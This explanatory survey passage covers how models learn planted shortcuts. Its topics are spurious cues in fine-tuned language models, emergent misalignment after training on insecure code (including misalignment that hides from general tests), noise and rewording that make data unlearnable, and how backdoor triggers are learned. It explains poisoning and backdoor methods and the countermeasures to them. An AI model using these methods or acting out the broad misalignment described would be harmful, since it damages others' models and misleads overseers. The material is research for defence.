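*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* tested Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, far larger than BERT or GPT-2, and compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the preferred answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also learns from good and bad answers but doesn't need them in pairs. Each model size was trained with each method on nine planted patterns at two doses, which produced 162 trained models.

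The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three model sizes. The first number in each cell is the accuracy when the pattern affected 10% of the training data, and the second is the accuracy when it affected 90%.

| Task | Pattern in the preferred answers | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | Contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
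| Questions about a document | Contain certain common words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions about a document | Come only from the last 70% of the document | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions about a document | Are always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Maths problems | Contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
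| Maths problems | Are always between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |

The other three patterns were about following instructions. In two of them, almost every model scored near zero at both doses, and in the third the changes were small.

Planting dates or common words hardly affected accuracy, even at 90%. The models may still have learned them, because the researchers measured accuracy, which can stay the same while irrelevant years become much more common. In the experiments of Lovering and Cruz, the planted feature was in the input and competed with the intended feature to determine the output. Here it is in the answer, so a model can learn to mention a year and also to answer correctly.

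The large drops came from patterns that changed the substance of the answers. When 90% of the preferred answers were "no answer", supervised fine-tuning reduced accuracy to 10.8%, and the 70-billion-parameter model did worst, at 7%. But most of the data showed questions being declined, so learning to decline them is hardly a shortcut. The comparison also has no models trained on clean data, so the harm done when 10% of the data has the pattern is unknown.

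### Planted cues in prompts

Newer models still learn a cue when it is in the prompt. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 maths problems, for which it doesn't. In each run they attached one cue to all the factual questions, then tested the model on maths problems with and without the cue.

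The model searched on 40.1% of a set of school maths problems with a cue that looked like a label from a web index, and on 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 83.0% with the cue and 84.4% without, because a model can search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. A developer who checked only the answers would have missed the extra searches.

The researchers also varied the share of questions carrying the cue that were factual, using a different cue and harder maths problems. When all of them were factual, the cue raised needless searches by 21.7 percentage points. The increase was about 12 points when 90% or 80% were factual, and zero at 70%. The researchers suggest a threshold, but they trained only one model per condition, so the sudden drop between 80% and 70% may be partly chance.

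Perfect correlation was not always enough for a cue to work. When Yang and colleagues attached code-like cues to the maths problems, the model did not start running code on factual questions. It had also made little progress in maths during training, while its accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%. They conclude that a model associates a cue with a tool only if it has learned to use the tool well. This is plausible, but maths and factual questions also differ in other ways that might explain the result.

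The cue's meaning also mattered. A code-like cue attached to the factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The model could presumably detect this cue as easily as the web-index label, so the cue's description length alone would not have predicted the difference. A cue's effect may depend on how readily the model connects it with a particular behaviour, which is determined by associations from pretraining.

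*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) supports the same conclusion with models trained by reinforcement learning to rate image quality. Their training prompts contained cues that matched the right rating. Two of the cues stated the quality directly, and the model already responded to them before this training. When the researchers reversed those cues at test time, the rank correlation between the model's ratings and people's fell from about 0.88 to about zero. If the model had followed the reversed cues alone, the correlation should have been strongly negative, so the image probably still had some influence. Models trained with the same cues assigned at random hardly reacted to the reversal.

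All these experiments set one planted feature against one intended feature. Ordinary training data contain many candidate features, and Cruz and colleagues warn that models may then behave in more complicated ways. Even with two candidates, models can differ in which one they learn. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 79 small language models trained to turn statements into questions, using data that fitted two different grammatical rules. All of them were perfect on that kind of data, but on sentences where the rules gave different results, some followed one rule and some the other. None of the planted-feature experiments used a current frontier model, so the doses they found may not carry over to one.

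### When the easier solution is a broad trait

The researchers in these experiments knew which feature was meant to be easy because they had planted it, but fine-tuning can also lead to an easy solution that nobody planted. In one such case, called *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task behaves harmfully on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a list of 48 fixed in advance. Most of the effect went away when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

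At least two rules fit the insecure code. The narrow one is to write bad code, and the broad one is to behave badly in general. Every training example is about code, so the data can't separate them. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. According to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Soligo and colleagues used measures of efficiency and stability to show that the broad solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) also describes them as arguing that the model learns the broad solution because it is easier for the optimiser.

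An easy solution need not be superficial. "Tuesday" is easy because it is always the same word, while behaving badly in general may be easy because the model was pretrained on a lot of text by and about malicious people. Strengthening traits it already represents could take less change than learning to behave badly on only one subject. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening single features directly, without any such fine-tuning, made up to 62% of answers misaligned.

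Nadaf ran something close to the causal test that Lovering's experiments lacked. In a 14-billion-parameter model, he found a small set of internal directions that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. However, the model with the blocked directions didn't learn the narrow behaviour either. The result therefore shows that the broad trait depends on those directions, but not that a model will learn the narrow rule once the broad one is unavailable.

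Changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce the narrow solution either. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several schedules, including some that restarted at a high rate. No run behaved clearly better in general while fitting the advice as well as the others. This doesn't prove that training can't reach such a solution.

Researchers still disagree about why training on narrow data has such broad effects, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes, and the effect varies between set-ups. In Nadaf's training runs, the model trained on insecure code was no more misaligned than the one trained on the security-course version. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that response lengths in its data explained most of an effect in which a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. Response length was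 an easy surface feature that nobody had meant to include in an experiment on broad traits. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models could again become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

Harmless examples on other subjects are the natural counterexamples to the broad rule. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) mixed harmless data into the training set, which made the misaligned behaviour conditional without removing it. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, general tests no longer revealed the misalignment, but it remained on prompts that resembled the training data.

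## Noise and rewording that make data useless for training

A website that doesn't want companies to train on its pictures needs displacement, as with the coloured squares that made a network lose what it knew about photographs. But visitors would notice coloured squares. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) instead used noise that people can hardly see, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Networks trained on the altered pictures did little better than guessing on unaltered ones.

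Security researchers also call this an availability attack, because it makes data unavailable for training. The name is unrelated to the availability of a feature.

### Noise that lowers the training loss

Huang and colleagues assume that the owner can alter the pictures only once, before publishing them, and has no control over the training. The owner doesn't know which network the trainer will use, so they make the noise with a network of their own, the source model. The objective is

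min over θ of the average over all pictures of [ min over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with no pixel changed by more than 8/255,

where x is a picture, y its label, δ the noise, θ the source model's parameters and L the loss. Because both the parameters and the noise serve to lower the same loss, researchers call this a min-min objective. In practice the owner alternates between the two:

1. Train the source model on the altered pictures for a few steps.
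2. Keep the model fixed. For each picture, work out which small change to each pixel would lower the loss, make that change, and cut back any pixel that has gone over the limit. Repeat this several times.
3. Return to the first step, and stop when the source model makes almost no errors on the altered pictures.

The source model gets only a few training steps per round. With more, it would probably lower the loss by learning the pictures themselves, leaving little loss for the noise to reduce.

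The method relies on the same effect as gradient starvation. Once the noise has removed most of the error on a picture, that picture has little influence on training. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that there is then nothing to learn from the picture applies to the source model, but the trainer starts with a different network, which at first makes many errors on the altered pictures and has to learn something to remove them. The noise therefore protects the pictures only if a new network learns the noise faster than it learns the pictures, so the noise must be a highly available feature.

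The researchers made two kinds of noise. Class-wise noise is the same for every picture with a given label, and sample-wise noise differs for each picture. The table shows how accurately ResNet-18, a common image network, classifies clean test pictures after training on clean or altered data.

| Collection | Guessing | Sample-wise noise: clean → altered | Class-wise noise: clean → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
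| House numbers (SVHN) | 10% | 96.0 → 8.2% | 96.0 → 9.1% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 94.8 → 19.9% | 95.0 → 16.4% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1% | 71.0 → 14.8% | 70.5 → 4.0% |
| Larger photographs, 100 classes (from ImageNet) | 1% | 60.4 → 12.2% | 76.5 → 2.7% |

Random noise that differed from picture to picture did not harm training. Random noise shared by a whole class did, but only after about 15 passes through the data, so a trainer who stopped early could avoid the harm. The optimised noise harmed training throughout.

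Noise that *raises* the loss of an already trained network also protects pictures if the owner optimises it for long enough, so low loss can't be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10, this noise reduced the accuracy of networks trained on the protected pictures to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. The noise contains real features of the wrong class, so a network may learn, for example, to label a picture "dog" because it has faint cat features.

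### A shortcut, though not always a linear one

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for a property shared by the different kinds of noise. They subtracted the clean pictures from the altered ones and trained a linear model to predict the label from the noise alone. A linear model gives each pixel a weight for each class, adds up the weighted pixels and picks the class with the highest total. It fitted 100% of the labels for four kinds of noise and 91.5% for a fifth, compared with 49.9% for clean pictures. The noise was therefore almost *linearly separable* by class, even when it was sample-wise noise, which Huang and colleagues had believed to have no explicit connection with the label.

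Yu and colleagues then made separable noise without using pictures or networks. They assigned each class a corner of a many-dimensional cube, drew random points around each corner, turned every number into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels and scaled the result down until it was faint. Making the noise for CIFAR-10 took less than 3 seconds, compared with about an hour for the loss-lowering noise. The new noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.7% to 13.5%.

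One of the paper's own tests suggests that separability is not sufficient for protection, although the paper describes it as sufficient. When the noise had a separate value for each pixel instead of each patch, accuracy stayed high under normal training, which randomly crops and flips pictures. Shifting a picture by a few pixels probably scrambles such fine noise but leaves most of an 8-pixel patch in place. So the noise must also stay recognisable after the trainer's usual processing.

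Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, optimised the noise using only a linear classifier. They trained the classifier on the clean pictures, then adjusted the noise so that the classifier would predict the label from the noise alone and assign equal probability to every class from what remained of the picture. This took 41 seconds for CIFAR-10. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 92.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.0% to 2.3% on 100 classes of ImageNet.

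The networks' failure on clean pictures does not show that they had learned the noise. To test that, Liu and colleagues added the noise from a randomly chosen training picture to another picture, so that noise and content usually indicated different labels. Such a picture is like the negative review that contains "Tuesday". Their network gave the label that matched the noise for 96.4% of test pictures, so it relied almost entirely on the noise rather than the content.

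The swapping test by Liu and colleagues also helps with a dispute over whether protective noise must be linearly separable. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) found that *autoregressive* noise protects pictures without being linearly separable. This noise computes each pixel from its neighbours using a fixed rule, with a different rule for each class. A linear model fitted only 39.6% of the labels from the noise, compared with 53.9% from clean pictures. Yet networks trained on the noise followed it 99.5% of the time in the swapping test, so it is clearly a nonlinear shortcut. Because a small convolutional network can separate the noise, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest calling it "simple" rather than "linearly separable".

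*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) describes a variant of the loss-lowering noise that a linear model can separate perfectly by class. But when the noise was swapped between pictures, networks trained on it predicted the noise's class only 18% of the time. The noise may work only with the picture it was made for. So a linear model may be able to read noise that a deep network doesn't rely on in the same way.

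Liu and colleagues also propose that protective noise makes a deep network behave more like a linear one. They tested this by changing each test picture with a single small step in the most harmful direction, an attack that tends to work well against linear models. Networks trained with noise on half of their pictures lost between 1 and 25 points more accuracy than networks trained on clean data, depending on the kind of noise and the size of the step. But networks can become fragile for other reasons. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a linear classifier trained on protected pictures still gets more than 30% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures right, while deep networks fall to about 10%. If the noise merely made deep networks linear, they should do as well as the linear classifier.

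Zhu and colleagues prefer an explanation based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. They measured it between a network's internal representations of a clean picture and of the altered version. Accuracy tended to fall more when mutual information was lower, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across ten kinds of noise. But one of the ten was harmless random noise, and another was the researchers' own method, designed to reduce mutual information. Without those two, their figures give a correlation of about 0.57. Low mutual information may also be a result of the shortcut rather than a rival explanation, since a network that represents mainly the noise will represent the clean and altered versions of a picture differently.

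### Useful features that remain

A network can do badly on clean pictures and still have learned features that are useful for classifying them. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested for this by taking networks trained on protected CIFAR-10 pictures and retraining only the last layer on 5,000 clean pictures. An untrained network given the same retraining reached 36.0% accuracy, so a clearly higher score indicates that the network had learned useful features from the protected data.

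The best results were 70.0% for the loss-raising noise, 66.8% for class-wise random noise and 58.7% for autoregressive noise. The original loss-lowering noise of Huang and colleagues reached only 39.6% (sample-wise) and 34.1% (class-wise). Their noise therefore kept networks from learning much that was useful, while some other kinds mainly kept networks from using what they had learned.

With random and autoregressive noise, networks learned useful features in the first few passes and later lost them, which resembles the feature erosion described earlier. The figures above come from the best point in training, so a trainer would need some clean pictures to find that point. With the loss-raising noise, features improved throughout training, presumably because that noise is made of real features.

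Even 70% is far below the 94% accuracy that training on clean data gives. But low test accuracy may not be enough for an owner who cares about privacy if the network has still learned information about the pictures.

### When only some of the data carries noise

A data owner rarely controls all the data a model is trained on. When Huang and colleagues added noise to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the trained model's accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 19.9% when every image had noise. With noise on 40%, accuracy was 93.1%, almost as good as with clean data.

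Training on the clean 20% alone gave 84.3%, so the other 40,000 pictures added only 2.6 points. Liu and colleagues likewise found that adding 45,000 altered pictures helped no more than adding fewer than 5,000 clean ones. Altering pictures can still serve an owner who wants them to be nearly worthless to the trainer, but not one who wants to ruin the trainer's model.

Liu and colleagues explain this with gradients, the directions in which training pushes the parameters. In their measurements, the average gradient from altered pictures was almost perpendicular to the average gradient from clean ones. If the two were exactly perpendicular and a share α of the data had noise, each small step would lower the loss on clean pictures by an amount proportional to 1 − α. Putting noise on 80% of the data would therefore slow learning from the clean pictures to a fifth of its speed but wouldn't change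 its direction.

The film-review example gives reason to expect the same. Clean pictures, like positive reviews without "Tuesday", favour the mixed rule, so a network trained on a mix of clean and noisy pictures may use the noise where there is any and the content otherwise. It would do well on clean tests but could still follow the noise if somebody later added it to a picture.

Noise can protect one class or person from recognition if it covers all of their pictures. Huang and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 people in a face collection of 10,575 people. A network trained on the collection recognised those 50 in 16% of clean photographs and everyone else in 86%. But it could still judge quite well whether two clean photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned how to compare faces from the photographs of the other 10,525 people. This ability fell almost to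 chance only when the researchers altered the entire collection.

### Compression, filtering and adversarial training

Trainers can also process the pictures before training. Liu and colleagues tested several simple methods on CIFAR-10, and the table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test pictures. The JPEG format saves space by discarding fine detail, and lower quality settings discard more.

| Noise on the training pictures | Crops and flips only | Also greyscale | JPEG, quality 50 | JPEG, quality 10 |
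|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 88.8% | 87.9% | 83.9% |
| Loss-lowering (Huang and colleagues) | 24.8% | 89.2% | 55.1% | 80.9% |
| Synthetic patches (Yu and colleagues) | 23.9% | 82.8% | 34.7% | 79.3% |
| Autoregressive | 17.6% | 38.4% | 86.5% | 83.4% |
| From a linear classifier (Liu and colleagues) | 12.9% | 17.0% | 50.9% | 76.7% |

Converting the pictures to greyscale removed all of the original method's protection, which suggests that its noise was mostly colour. None of the types of noise in the table protected the data against every treatment. Strong compression recovered most of the accuracy in each case, and it lowered the accuracy of a model trained on clean pictures by only about 8 points.

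Adversarial training is slower but works against most kinds of noise. For each picture, the training program repeatedly adds the small disturbance that most increases the loss, so the network can't depend on faint patterns. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* explains that loss-lowering noise makes the loss small for the published picture but not for disturbed versions of it, which leaves error to learn from. It proposes a min-min-max objective, which chooses noise that keeps the loss low even under the worst disturbance. A year later, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues changed some settings of adversarial training and reached 87.1% accuracy with pictures protected this way, compared with 87.2% with clean pictures, so hardly any protection was left.

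They also used the separability result to build a countermeasure that takes less computation. If a linear model can separate the classes by their noise, its weights show roughly what the noise looks like, and the trainer can subtract that pattern from every picture. This raised accuracy from 14.5% to 90.0% for class-wise loss-lowering noise. It made no difference for autoregressive noise, which a linear model can't separate by class. Only one of the eleven kinds of noise they tried withstood both this method and adversarial training, and it included a pixel changed by more than the usual visibility limit.

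A trainer can also purify the pictures with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise and can clean existing ones too. *To See is Not to Learn* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this partly bypasses earlier protective noise. The owner has to choose the noise before the trainer tries any of these methods and can't change copies the trainer has already made.

### Training that starts from a pretrained network

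All the accuracies so far come from networks that started with random parameters. The two-weight calculation predicts that pretraining should make the planted feature less dominant. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Priors Backfire*. They gave networks pretrained on ImageNet a new output layer and fine-tuned all the layers on protected pictures.

| Noise on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 from random parameters | ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet |
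|---|---|---|
| Loss-lowering, class-wise | 16.4% | 61.8% |
| Robust loss-lowering | 15.2% | 74.5% |
| Synthetic patches | 13.5% | 54.2% |
| Optimised to transfer between networks | 10.7% | 82.7% |
| Optimised as a game between owner and trainer | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| BAIT, the researchers' own method | 10.2% | 14.4% |

The pretrained network reached 84.1% on clean pictures. Compared with that baseline, one kind of noise had almost no effect on it, and three others lost most of their effect. The game-based noise still worked on this network, but ResNet-50, a larger version, reached 71.4% despite it.

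The low learning rate used in fine-tuning might also have weakened the noise. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because the protection steadily returned when the researchers replaced the pretrained layers one after another with random ones. Another possible cause is that the noise had in most cases been optimised on untrained source models, but making the loss-lowering noise with a pretrained source model only reduced accuracy from 61.8% to 59.8%.

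The pretraining data also mattered. With loss-lowering noise on CIFAR-10, a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs, reached 48.6% accuracy, while one pretrained on house numbers reached 28.3%. All six kinds of noise showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10. The results on CIFAR-100 were less consistent, and for two of the six kinds, pretraining on house numbers helped more than pretraining on CIFAR-10. Overall, though, the evidence supports the idea that a network resists the noise because it can already extract the intended feature.

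BAIT, short for "binding artificial perturbations to incorrect targets", also alternates between training a model and adjusting the noise. The model learns to label a picture of, say, a cat with the "cat" noise as "cat", as it would in normal training. The noise is then adjusted so that the model labels a picture of a cat with the "truck" noise as "truck". Earlier methods only required the noise to agree with the content, while BAIT requires the noise to determine the label when the two conflict. BAIT starts with wrong labels that the model rates as plausible, then uses random ones, and finally the least plausible. The first stage alone lowered the pretrained network's accuracy to 23.7%, and all three together lowered it to 14.4%.

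So pretraining does not fully protect against an equally faint planted feature if the planter accounts for the pretraining. But on CIFAR-100, BAIT reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy only from 55.7% to 20.8%, where guessing would give 1%. JPEG compression at quality 10 restored accuracy to 68.1%, close to the 74.0% for clean pictures compressed the same way.

These networks also had an untrained output layer, so they could not do the task before training. Planted features should interfere less with training a language model that can already answer the questions in its fine-tuning data.

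### Planted words

Li and Liu adapted the min-min method to text in 2023. Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so they used the loss gradient to estimate which replacement word would lower the loss most. They then looked for reusable patterns among the replacements. According to *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (Java, Shahid and Agarwal, 2024), the method needs access to a model's parameters and had worked only on small models, such as BERT, with a few thousand examples.

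Java and colleagues developed RegText, which uses word counts to choose words that are rare but strongly associated with a label. It measures association with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would by chance. In the film-review data, where half of the reviews are positive, a word found only in positive reviews scores log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, and a word equally common in both kinds scores 0. RegText then subtracts a penalty that grows with the word's frequency. Both "good" and the name of an admired director may indicate a positive review, but "good" is common, so RegText rejects it and keeps the name. The owner inserts the chosen words at random places without changing the labels.

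The emphasis on rare words comes from an argument that a word's total influence on training falls as the word becomes more frequent. Java and colleagues also observed this in a small sentiment classifier. They report that GPT-4o and Llama models fine-tuned on the altered data did worse on sentiment-type tasks than before fine-tuning. The words may not act as a shortcut, though. The published procedure draws them at random from one ranked list, with no mention of matching them to each example's label. Without such matching, the insertions would weaken the link between word and label, and some of the damage might come from the clutter they add to the text.

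These methods depend on the task having a few fixed labels. Every positive review has the same correct output, so one word can predict that output for all 500. When a model learns to solve maths problems or write programs, nearly every example has a different answer. Adding the same word to every example wouldn't help the model predict any of the answers, and a separate cue for each answer would be useless beyond that example.

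In *TextCloak*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) retested the older methods on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, using exam questions, maths and programming. Fine-tuning on clean data gave an average accuracy of 69.4%. Li and Liu's method reduced this by 1.9 percentage points and RegText by 1.8. Adding five random words to the end of each question reduced it by 2.7, so on these tasks the carefully chosen words did no more harm than random ones.

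### A rewriting model rewarded for damage

TextCloak doesn't specify what the planted feature should be. It trains a language model to reword questions, leaves the answers unchanged, and rewards rewordings that make a simulated fine-tuning run turn out badly. Each round has four steps:

1. The rewriting model produces four versions of a small batch of questions.
2. For each version, the program takes a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, trains it for one step on the reworded batch, and measures its loss on a few clean questions.
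3. The version's reward is that loss, minus a penalty if an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, or one of naturalness, falls below 0.9.
4. The program adjusts the rewriting model to make the versions with above-average rewards more likely.

Once trained, the rewriting model can protect about 1,200 questions in a few minutes. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on clean test questions, averaged over three runs.

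| Data set | Before fine-tuning | After clean data | After random words | After TextCloak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science, multiple choice (ARC-Challenge) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 91.2% | 37.7% |
| Medical exams, multiple choice (MedQA) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 62.8% | 41.2% |
| Many subjects, multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 47.9% | 39.9% |
| Reading comprehension, multiple choice (RACE) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 87.6% | 83.8% |
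| Competition maths (MATH) | 20.7% | 38.5% | 36.6% | 34.5% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 74.0% | 80.2% | 74.0% | 72.9% |

The average drop is 17.7 points, but two multiple-choice sets account for most of it. TextCloak was meant to extend protection to open-ended answers, but on the two tasks of that kind it did little more harm than random words, and the programming test had only 32 problems. On some sets, training on protected data still gave much of the benefit of training on clean data. For example, clean data raised the maths score by 17.8 points and protected data raised it by 13.8.

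The drop on school science is too large to be chance. The model got far worse than it had been before fine-tuning, so it did more than fail to learn.

The results on other models vary widely. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B scored 57.2% after fine-tuning on protected school science questions and 86.2% after fine-tuning on clean ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 19.0% and 64.9%, respectively. But before fine-tuning, the two models scored 21.6% and 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They probably knew many of the answers but gave them in a form the test didn't accept, so part of the apparent protection may be a failure to learn the format. Oddly, random words reduced a larger Qwen model to 12.3% on MMLU-Pro, below the 16.5% it reached with TextCloak.

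Zhao, Ma and colleagues also considered a trainer who knows about the protection. Changing the text to lower case, removing punctuation or spaces, and paraphrasing it left the protection largely effective. Adversarial training helped the trainer most. The protection also had less effect on full fine-tuning, which changes all the model's parameters, than on LoRA and similar methods.

They then mixed the protected questions with clean ones. When only 20% of the school science data was protected and the rest came from a similar clean collection, accuracy still fell from 91.2% to 40.8%. When the clean questions came from the same collection, it fell from 91.7% to 49.2%. In the image experiments, protecting 20% of the data had made almost no difference.

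This is hard to explain as an ordinary shortcut. With 80% of the questions clean, a planted cue should at most teach the model a mixed rule, which would still do well on clean questions. Something in the protected text seems to damage the model's existing abilities.

The main evidence for a shortcut in *TextCloak* is a single maths problem in which the rewriting model inserted a phrase hinting at a step in the solution. A model trained on such hints might come to need them, but one example can't establish that. The swapping test used for pictures would be more informative. If rewording the test questions in the same way restored accuracy, or if inserting a cue from one question into another shifted the answer to the second, the model would be relying on the planted feature.

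One test removed the reward for damage, so the rewriting model had only to keep the meaning and sound natural. Its questions still reduced accuracy on medical exams to 47.0%, a drop of 20 points, compared with 26 for the full method. The reward mattered much more on school science, where accuracy in these tests was 74.4% without it and 42.7% with it. So on at least one data set, most of the harm came from something other than patterns selected to do harm.

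The rewording may sometimes change a detail, such as a number or a "not", that makes the published answer wrong, and the similarity score can stay high when this happens. But human and AI raters who compared 120 reworded questions with the originals and the answers found them almost as usable as clean text. When the researchers removed both penalties, the reworded questions had little to do with the originals, yet accuracy on school science was 89.6%, nearly as high as with clean data. Nonsensical questions alone evidently do little damage. Subtly wrong ones might do more, but the published tests don't distinguish that explanation from a shortcut.

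### Pictures with text

Models that answer questions about pictures learn from both the picture and the text, so a data owner can plant a feature in either. If the owner adds noise only to the picture, the model can still learn from the wording of the question. MMGuard, a method from Zhao, Tan and colleagues, therefore adds faint noise to the picture and a short trigger phrase to the text, and optimises both to lower the training loss.

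MMGuard also tries to control what the model attends to. These models convert a picture and a question into one sequence of small pieces, and at each step they give some pieces more weight than others. MMGuard optimises the noise and the trigger so that the model puts more weight on them and less on the parts that contain the answer. The purpose is similar to BAIT's, since the researchers expect a pretrained model to ignore a cue that merely agrees with the content. Because they don't know which model a trainer will use, they optimise against several at once.

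Zhao, Tan and colleagues report that fine-tuning on data protected by MMGuard consistently reduced performance across nine open-weight models and six data sets, even when the data's owner knew nothing about the trainer's model. They also report that the protection withstood purification, adversarial training and mixing with other data. MMGuard changes the image, the text and the model's attention together, so a drop in accuracy alone can't show which of these the model learned to rely on.

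## Backdoors: triggers planted among ordinary training examples

Unlike the owner of protected data, an attacker who plants a backdoor needs the trained model to work well on ordinary inputs, so the attacker leaves most of the data unchanged.

Suppose the film studio's agent adds ten reviews to the developer's original 1,000. All ten are negative, contain the word "Tuesday" and are labelled "positive", and no other review contains the word. The sentiment rule now gets 1,000 of the 1,010 labels right. The word rule gets only 510, because it labels every genuine positive review negative. Only the mixed rule, which follows sentiment unless the word appears, gets them all right. Unless the model memorises the ten reviews individually, it has to keep using sentiment and add an exception for the word, so the word makes the model's behaviour conditional rather than displacing sentiment.

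Security researchers call the examples that carry the trigger *poisoned*. The *attack success rate* is the share of trigger-carrying inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Attackers can also put triggers into human preference labels, and a model's provider can plant one as a protection, but most of the evidence on how models learn triggers comes from ordinary labelled examples.

Some attackers also leave the labels unchanged, so that a person checking the data finds no mistakes. In the film data, the agent could insert "Tuesday" into 50 of the genuine positive reviews. The sentiment rule would still fit every example, so the model wouldn't need the word to predict the labels. It would learn to link the word to positive reviews only if that link were easy enough to learn alongside the sentiment rule.

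*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks with false labels and attacks with correct labels on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. With a trigger and a false label on 1.5% of the training pictures, the network classified only 19.9% of triggered test pictures correctly in one set-up and 49.6% in another. With correct labels on the same share, it classified 75.6% correctly. When the share was raised to 5% with correct labels, accuracy on triggered pictures was 71.7% in a plain version of the attack and 41.9% in a version that also disturbs the poisoned pictures to make their real content harder for the network to use. The lower accuracy in the second version fits the two-weight model, in which a less available intended feature leaves more of the error for the planted one. Accuracy on pictures without the trigger stayed at 86% to 87% throughout.

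### How fast a model learns a trigger

If triggers are easy features, training should reduce the error on poisoned examples first. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks. In all nine cases, the loss on the poisoned pictures fell faster than the loss on the clean ones during the first few passes through the data. In six cases, it was almost zero after two passes. The loss tended to fall fastest for the attacks with the highest success rates.

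The pattern has exceptions. In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured learning speed for three attacks at various doses and trigger strengths. When the trigger was a small patch, the loss sometimes fell more slowly on poisoned pictures than on clean ones, although the network still ended up with a reliable backdoor. Wu and colleagues suspect that randomly cropping and flipping pictures during training interfered with such a small patch. Li and colleagues had switched off cropping and flipping because they weaken backdoors, so their result of nine out of nine partly reflects favourable conditions for the attacker.

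Learning speed depends on how strongly the poisoned pictures push the network in one direction, as well as on the trigger's availability. Poisoned pictures share a trigger and usually a label, so their pushes mostly agree, while clean pictures of cats and trucks push the network in different directions. Wu and colleagues found that gradients from poisoned pictures were larger than those from clean pictures and agreed with one another more. But when only 0.1% of the pictures were poisoned, their combined gradient was too weak to dominate training.

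Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, turned learning speed into a number. They multiply the loss on the poisoned examples by a factor β, which runs from 0 (the model ignores them) to 1 (they count like any others). The *backdoor learning slope* describes how quickly the loss on triggered test examples changes as β starts to rise from 0:

θ = −(2/π) × arctan(∂L/∂β at β = 0)

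The arctangent keeps the result between −1 and 1. If the loss falls at a rate of 1, θ is 0.5, and at a rate of 10, θ is 0.94. A value near 0 means the model hardly learns the trigger. The slope depended on the share of poisoned examples, the size and visibility of the trigger, and the complexity of the model.

A backdoor can be hard to learn when training penalises complicated decision rules. Cinà and colleagues found settings in which this penalty made a classifier resist the backdoor while remaining accurate on clean data. Even if a trigger is simple to detect, a rule that covers both sentiment and the trigger is more complicated than one that covers sentiment alone. Many of the classifiers they tested were small, with 1,500 training examples and two classes. A large language model has ample capacity to learn one more exception, so this protection may not carry over.

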